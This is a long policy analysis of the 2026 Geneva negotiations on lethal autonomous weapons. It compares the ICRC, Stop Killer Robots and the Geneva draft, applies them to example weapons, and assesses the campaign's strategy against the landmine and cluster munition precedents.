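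The order of the words was contentious too. Three days before the adoption, Bonnie Docherty urged states in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". When the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result, he spoke of "control and human judgment", according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Read strictly, that phrase leaves unclear who or what exercises the control. Russia told the same meeting that states should choose their own forms of human control. Turkey had already stated on record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. The text is not binding, and the November conference left open whether any later rules would be, as the Singaporean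 broadcaster CNA (2026) reported.

### The proposals side by side

Article 36 and the coalition start with a wide category of weapons, then separate those to prohibit from those to regulate. In the Article 36 paper *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, Richard Moyes (2020) describes the category as systems that apply force based on sensors and machine calculations. Stop Killer Robots (2025) likewise asked states for a broad definition, with both prohibitions and positive duties applying to the weapons it covers. Because a weapon can meet this definition without being banned, states have less reason to narrow it.

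In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turned part of this into treaty language. One clause would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that causes a weapon to attack. The other clause would restrict the remaining weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

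| | Article 36 and the coalition | ICRC | Geneva text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited for lack of control | Weapons that people cannot meaningfully control | Weapons with unpredictable effects | Weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war |
| Prohibited because of the target | Weapons that target people | Weapons that target people | No new prohibition |
| Rules for the rest | Meaningful human control in every use | Military objectives by nature only; limits on time, area, scale and situation; supervision | Control and human judgement, with a list of measures |
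| Setting | War, policing and border control | Mainly armed conflict | Armed conflict |

The largest difference in the table is between the Geneva text, which has no ban on targeting people, and the other positions. The ICRC and the coalition both want such a ban. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots nevertheless urged states to accept the Geneva draft as a basis for negotiations and add the ban later, and the ICRC also recommended this. The ICRC has continued to argue for the ban since the November conference. On 3 December it called for a specific prohibition in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog.

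The differences between the ICRC and the coalition are smaller. Nobody can meaningfully control an unpredictable weapon, but a predictable one can also be beyond meaningful control, for instance if it launches more attacks than one person can assess. The ICRC is stricter about targets. Its rule would bar an autonomous attack on a truck or a bridge, which become military objectives only through their use, location or purpose, while the coalition's general duty might allow such an attack under close control.

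### Five weapons under the rules

A ship's automatic missile defence would be legal under all the proposals. Incoming missiles are military by nature and resemble little else on radar, and the captain can switch the system on only when an attack threatens. An operator with half a second to veto a shot does not really control it, so control has to come from the decision to activate the system and from knowing what else is flying nearby. Near a civilian air route, the ship would need tighter limits or human approval of each target.

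The Harpy could remain in use, but not for every mission it can fly. Military radars are on the ICRC's list of acceptable targets, and the radar's signal triggers the attack, even though the crew may die. But the people who launch a Harpy may not know which radar it will find or who will be standing beside it. A short search over a stretch of coast that the commander has checked would satisfy the ICRC and probably the coalition, but a patrol of several hours over a city would not.

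Whether the Geneva text covers a Harpy depends on the target it is sent to attack. On the last day of the talks, in a session with a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded an understanding that a system counts as autonomous if it selects its own targets within a class. He distinguished such a class from a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The text therefore covers a Harpy sent after any radar of a certain type, but may not cover one sent against a single known air-defence battery.

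The ICRC and the coalition would both ban an armed border sentry that fires at people it detects, even in a zone closed to civilians, because a soldier who walks into the zone may be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. A sentry that raises an alarm and waits for a guard to approve each shot is not an autonomous weapon and would stay legal, provided the guard has the time and information to judge. Under the Geneva text, a state could keep the automatic version in wartime if it could use it within the laws of war. The text would not apply at a peacetime border, where human rights law would have to govern the sentry's use.

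A drone may lose its radio link and finish its attack by image recognition. How the proposals treat it depends on who chose the target. If the pilot marked a particular tank and the software only follows it for the last few hundred metres, a person selected the target and the drone is not an autonomous weapon. All the proposals would allow this, though the pilot can no longer abort once the link is lost and should take that into account before marking a target. If the drone loses the link and then looks for a target of its own, it becomes an autonomous weapon. The ICRC would let it attack a tank, within limits on time and area, but not a car or a person. It also would not let the drone attack a petrol station, even one that was supplying the army at the time.

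A swarm overseen by one operator could be legal or illegal depending on how many separate judgements the operator has to make. Article 36 accepted in 2013 that one attack may include several targets, but argued that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target and its surroundings. Twenty drones sent against a column of tanks that the operator has studied could pass the coalition's test. The same drones hunting separately across a town would fail it, and would also fail the ICRC's test if the operator could not foresee how they would divide up the targets. The Geneva approach of limiting the number of engagements would have a similar effect, but no state has agreed to a particular number.

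### Whether the design would work

The word "meaningful" is vague, and even supporters of the standard have used it in different ways. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, while others did not specify individual attacks. They could mean control over the weapon as a whole or over its critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. The swarm operator might have control in one of these senses but not another.

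A vague rule can still be useful. Courts already apply the proportionality rule, which gives no formula, but meaningful human control lacks the decades of military practice behind that rule. Russia also wants every state to choose its own form of control, so the word "meaningful" in a treaty would probably restrain states very little. The list of measures matters much more, because a court can establish whether a commander set a time limit, what it was, and whether the weapon could exceed it. None of the proposals gives a maximum duration or area. No single figure would suit both a warship and an infantry unit, so states would have to set the numbers in their military manuals.

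Another objection is that a ban on targeting people would still allow attacks on vehicles with people inside. This seems right as a criticism of the dignity argument, since the crew of a tank die as surely as soldiers on foot. But the ICRC bases the distinction more on the risk of mistakes. A tank remains a military object, while a person can surrender or be wounded, and a weapon may mistake a farmer for a fighter. The ICRC also gives an example of a vehicle whose status changes, a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the strike.

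That example shows why the ICRC needs both of its clauses. With only a ban on targeting people, an army could program a drone to attack cars and kill much the same people. The other clause closes this loophole by limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Earlier Geneva drafts contained a version of that limit, but states removed it before the final session.

Verification is a harder problem. An inspector can count warheads, but a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous. Turkey said in September that the Geneva text should not require states to share source code or training data, and other arms producers would presumably insist on the same. Even an inspector who had the code would learn only what the weapon could do, not what limits its users set on a given day.

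Evidence is easier to get after an attack. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage still held readable code, and records kept by a weapon could show when a person last chose or approved a target. The loss of the traceability requirement in September is therefore serious. The treaty would have to work like the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspection system and depends on military discipline, national courts and the consequences of exposure. That may be enough to keep banned autonomous weapons out of most arsenals and off the open market, but it would not reassure a government that expects its enemy to cheat in secret.

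The prohibitions might also cover no actual weapons. No government will admit that it owns a weapon that "cannot comply" with the laws of war, and almost any weapon can comply somewhere, even if only in an empty desert. The Geneva prohibitions have this weakness, and so does the coalition's prohibition on weapons that inherently lack human control, unless the treaty specifies which features make control impossible. The ban on targeting people avoids this problem because it clearly covers automatic sentries and drones that hunt individuals.

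Others worry that the rules reach too far. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari observes that the September definition covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of" selecting and killing without an operator's intervention. In a modern network, a distant sensor might belong to such a combination for only a few minutes. Sari suggests that states might have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. This would be a burden, but the two-tier approach would not make the sensor illegal, whereas a total ban with such a broad definition could have.

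The scope of the ICRC's clause on people is a more awkward question, because the clause might cover anti-personnel mines. Its wording closely follows the definition of these mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them, and a mine does, in a crude way, attack whoever sets off its sensor. European states have recently left that treaty because of threats from Russia, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Governments that have just regained the right to lay mines are unlikely to accept a clause that might prohibit them again, so negotiators would probably have to state whether mines are included.

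## The campaign's strategy, its results and its critics

Several founders of Stop Killer Robots had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and the coalition set out to repeat the method that had succeeded there. Campaigners first present the weapon as a humanitarian problem, so that diplomats have to discuss injured civilians as well as military usefulness. Organisations in many countries then form a coalition around one simple demand. They publish a list of each government's stated position, which shows hesitant governments how many others already support the demand. Once a majority wants a treaty, the coalition presses for negotiations. If a few states use a consensus rule to block them, friendly governments move the talks to another forum, where the majority can write the treaty.

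### The earlier campaigns

The landmine campaign went through all these steps in five years. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In May 1996 a CCW conference tightened the rules on mines without banning them, and that October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed. The United States stayed out after the other governments refused it exceptions, including one for mines in Korea.

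The treaty banning cluster munitions came about the same way. In November 2006 a CCW conference declined to negotiate a ban, so Norway started its own talks. In May 2008, fifteen months after the first meeting in Oslo, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin.

Blinding lasers are the exception, because the CCW itself banned them pre-emptively in 1995. The ICRC (2026) cites this ban as proof that early action works. But governments gave up very little, because the protocol forbids only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs.

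Landmine campaigners could bring survivors to press conferences, but Stop Killer Robots had no survivors to bring when it launched in 2013. Instead, a friendly-looking robot handed out leaflets in London's Parliament Square. The campaign's name could also get a technical subject into the news, since few newspapers would put the diplomats' term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", in a headline. "Killer robots" could make the weapons sound repugnant before any army depended on them.

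### From the first talks to a majority

The CCW agreed to take up the subject in November 2013, only seven months after the campaign's launch, and experts first met in May 2014. In December 2016 states set up the formal Group of Governmental Experts, which began work a year later. After four years of talks, Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* reported that 86 countries had attended the latest session and that most states now wanted binding law.

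Then the process slowed. By 2019 the expert group had a list of guiding principles and was considering how to "operationalize" them. Human Rights Watch (2019) told delegates that it did not understand what this meant, or why delegates should discuss best practices for weapons that, according to the CCW, did not exist yet. The campaign had high hopes for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, which Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* called a "final chance" for the CCW. The conference gave the experts ten more days of talks but no mandate to negotiate. Human Rights Watch afterwards argued that the CCW was unlikely to deliver a treaty because its members had no common purpose, it relied on consensus, it set no deadlines, and it could not guarantee that everyone concerned could take part.

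Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a resolution by majority vote. Resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly, often with different totals because attendance differs. The committee votes were as follows:

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
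| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' draft, with a view to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

Support was about as broad in 2026 as in 2023, while the request had become stronger. Comparing the full Assembly's 152 votes in December 2023 with the committee's 163 in October 2026 would wrongly suggest that support grew. The important change was that the United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two. The other opponents in 2026 were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

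At least 96 states took part in the New York consultations in May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). At the consultations, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric Egger repeated their call for a binding treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

The number of states ready to negotiate in Geneva rose quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 of them in September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, a majority.

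The count of 70 parties is the most useful figure for judging what could happen in Geneva, but it is easy to confuse with larger ones. The 163 governments that voted for the 2026 resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be binding. Campaigners also cite a list of about 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty, some of which have no vote in the CCW.

On paper, 70 states are enough to start negotiations. As Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August, Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of the parties to have the UN Secretary-General convene a negotiating conference, open to all states. But Article 8 also says that states must adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that it could still veto the protocol's adoption.

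### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States had two draft mandates to consider when the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Stop Killer Robots insisted on the one-year deadline and said that states should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol.

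Russia started the first dispute, which was over procedure. The week before, it had blocked the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. It wanted observer organisations to speak only at the end of the day, and the whole segment to stop if any state complained that a speech was political. Its target was the European Union, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. On Monday Russia blocked the review conference's agenda too, and delegates continued in informal closed meetings without the observers.

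The majority kept growing, and by midweek Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported a binding protocol or were open to one. The United States instead asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany backed an "international instrument", a term that does not specify whether it would be legally binding.

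*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last two days. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, which lobbies for a treaty, but the news agencies reported the same outcome. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the important words of the draft in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon somebody suggested a "framework protocol", but hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant. During the night the pro-treaty states gave up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning, the draft said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three negotiators had removed both.

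Under the final text, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, and a group of experts will report in 2028. The text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries pressing for rules had softened their position because they feared going home with nothing.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", although she acknowledged that it could also be seen less favourably, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP that the process should determine which weapons the law can ban and which it can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

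Campaigners were much less pleased. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said that states were putting off the decision for two more years. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, a US group concerned with the risks of AI. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he urged states to move the issue to another forum. In The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a diplomat from a pro-treaty country said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

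The experts' 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Their new mandate is to produce the instrument itself, so states have moved one step forward. They have hardly moved on the two questions that matter most to the campaign. The new instrument may still be voluntary, and any single state can still block its adoption. The campaigners' reading therefore seems closer to the truth, though Nakamitsu is right that the talks could have ended with no mandate at all.

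Russia took most of the blame for an outcome that also suited other governments. The United States got a process with no commitment to binding law, and Britain never had to block anything in public. If Russia dropped its objections, the pro-treaty states would find out how many other governments had been relying on it to object for them.

### Does the landmine model fit?

The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaign had copied its predecessors too closely. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so this was friendly criticism. A landmine is an object that an army can count, photograph and destroy, but autonomy is a function that software can add to almost any weapon, so a list of banned objects will not capture it. The landmine campaign could also point to tens of thousands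 of amputees, while the new campaign was asking governments to imagine future victims.

Critics also doubted the campaign's message. Earlier campaigners had shown that mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, and the new campaign said much the same about robots. But robots, unlike mines, will get better at this as sensors improve. In a 2019 article, Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to put human dignity first, because that argument does not depend on what machines can do. They favoured requiring human control rather than banning a class of weapon.

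The coalition has since moved a long way in that direction by including a general duty of human control in its 2019 treaty proposal. The lack of victims has been a weaker objection since the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Part of it still holds, because nobody can tell from a wound whether a person or a program picked the target. Specialists had to work that out from the wreckage, whereas the cause of a mine injury is clear from the injury itself.

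### The trouble with "killer robots"

Other critics say the name misleads people. It brings to mind the humanoid machines of the *Terminator* films, which have a will of their own, while the weapons now in use are small aircraft with a camera and a cheap computer. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down students and politicians. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, replied in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the film left out the defences people would build and assumed that governments would mass-produce such weapons and let terrorists get them.

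The name also helped governments deflect criticism, because it made denials like Britain's in 2013 sound reassuring. Some campaigners recognised this problem, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 put "pink eyed terminators" in the title of a 2020 paper to contrast them with a "clear-eyed response".

In the campaign's defence, its name first had to draw attention to the subject, and it did. The subject reached the CCW within months, and news agencies were still using the phrase in headlines in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute's film has also proved more accurate than Scharre's reply, at least about small drones that recognise their targets, though nobody has seen swarms like those in the film. The name probably did most harm in the early years, when governments could still treat the whole subject as fiction.

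### "Ban or bust"

Some supporters of regulation accuse the campaign of a "ban or bust" attitude, which they think has prevented rules that countries could have agreed on. Scharre has suggested several smaller steps, such as a ban limited to weapons that target people, or a general principle on the role of human judgement in war. The United States has promoted voluntary standards, including a 2023 political declaration on military AI that more than 50 states have endorsed.

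Cluster munitions offer the best evidence for this charge. In 2011, three years after the Dublin treaty, the CCW considered a weaker protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States supported the protocol and said it would have to give up a large part of its own stockpile. Campaigners and about 50 states rejected the text because it would have given legal cover to newer munitions. No protocol followed, and no specific rule covered the large stockpiles outside the Dublin treaty. When the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, the newer ones would still have been legal under the failed protocol, so it is hard to say how much harm the refusal did.

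The charge is out of date for autonomous weapons. The coalition gave up its demand for a total ban in 2019, and by 2026 it was willing to start from a Geneva draft that left out its top priority, a ban on targeting people. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", which is about the least any campaign could ask for. The charge does fit the campaign's advice to reject any mandate short of a protocol, but its closest allies among governments ignored that advice.

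### Who gained from the delay

The most damaging criticism is that the campaign stayed with the CCW talks in Geneva too long. Canada invited states to negotiate a separate treaty five months after the CCW failed to ban landmines, and Norway acted at once when the CCW failed on cluster munitions. The talks on autonomous weapons were still in the CCW five years after the failure of 2021. In that time the weapons went from prototypes to the battlefield, and states that wanted no treaty could cite the talks as proof that they took the matter seriously. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into a requirement, which rewards states willing to withhold agreement.

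The campaign had decent reasons to stay in the CCW. The CCW includes the United States, Russia, China and most other makers of these weapons, and its experts produced a shared definition and a list of control measures that a treaty made elsewhere could reuse. The campaign also could not leave by itself, because a coalition of organisations cannot convene a treaty conference. No government had offered to lead separate negotiations, as Canada did on landmines and Norway did on cluster munitions. Austria came closest with a large conference in Vienna in April 2024, but it did not open negotiations there.

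The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has become a less and less promising forum since 2021. Its last new protocol dates from 2003. On the weekend before the November conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, said that Norway and others should prepare a "parallel process" modelled on those that produced the treaties against mines and cluster munitions.

### A treaty without the main military powers

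States that want to negotiate outside the CCW have two main choices. They could hold independent talks, as Canada and Norway did, or use the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria used a consensus rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, but within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined in 2020. Talks in the Assembly would also be open to states that are not parties to the CCW, and countries that dislike a text would have to vote against it openly.

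The United States and Russia would very likely stay out of a treaty at first, whichever forum negotiated it. They have never joined the landmine treaty, and neither have China, India and Pakistan. Even without them, the treaty's members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries making mines fell from over 50 to about a dozen. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants dropped from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, although new wars have since pushed them up again. The cluster munition treaty also affected countries that had not joined it. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate.

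Both treaties are now under strain. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed within two months. Ukraine, which cannot leave during a war under the treaty's terms, declared that it had suspended its obligations. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports new threats of states buying and spreading cluster munitions.

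More than 150 states remain in the landmine treaty, so it has not collapsed. But the five that left all border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they left when they thought they might have to fight. Autonomous weapons look most attractive in that situation, because they keep working when the enemy jams the radio link and they make up for a shortage of soldiers. The same governments would probably refuse a treaty that banned their autonomous weapons while Russia kept its own. They might accept one that allowed autonomous attacks on tanks and missiles, as the two-tier proposals do within limits.

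A treaty of this kind would do little for people in Zaporizhzhia as long as Russia stayed outside it. It could do more in countries that buy their weapons abroad, and in policing, where governments can't cite the threat of a foreign army as a reason to refuse. Much would depend on whether suppliers joined, since the ban on mines worked partly because so many producers did. The important producers for autonomous drones include the makers of chips and cameras, many of them in the United States, South Korea and Japan, whose governments all resisted binding rules in Geneva.
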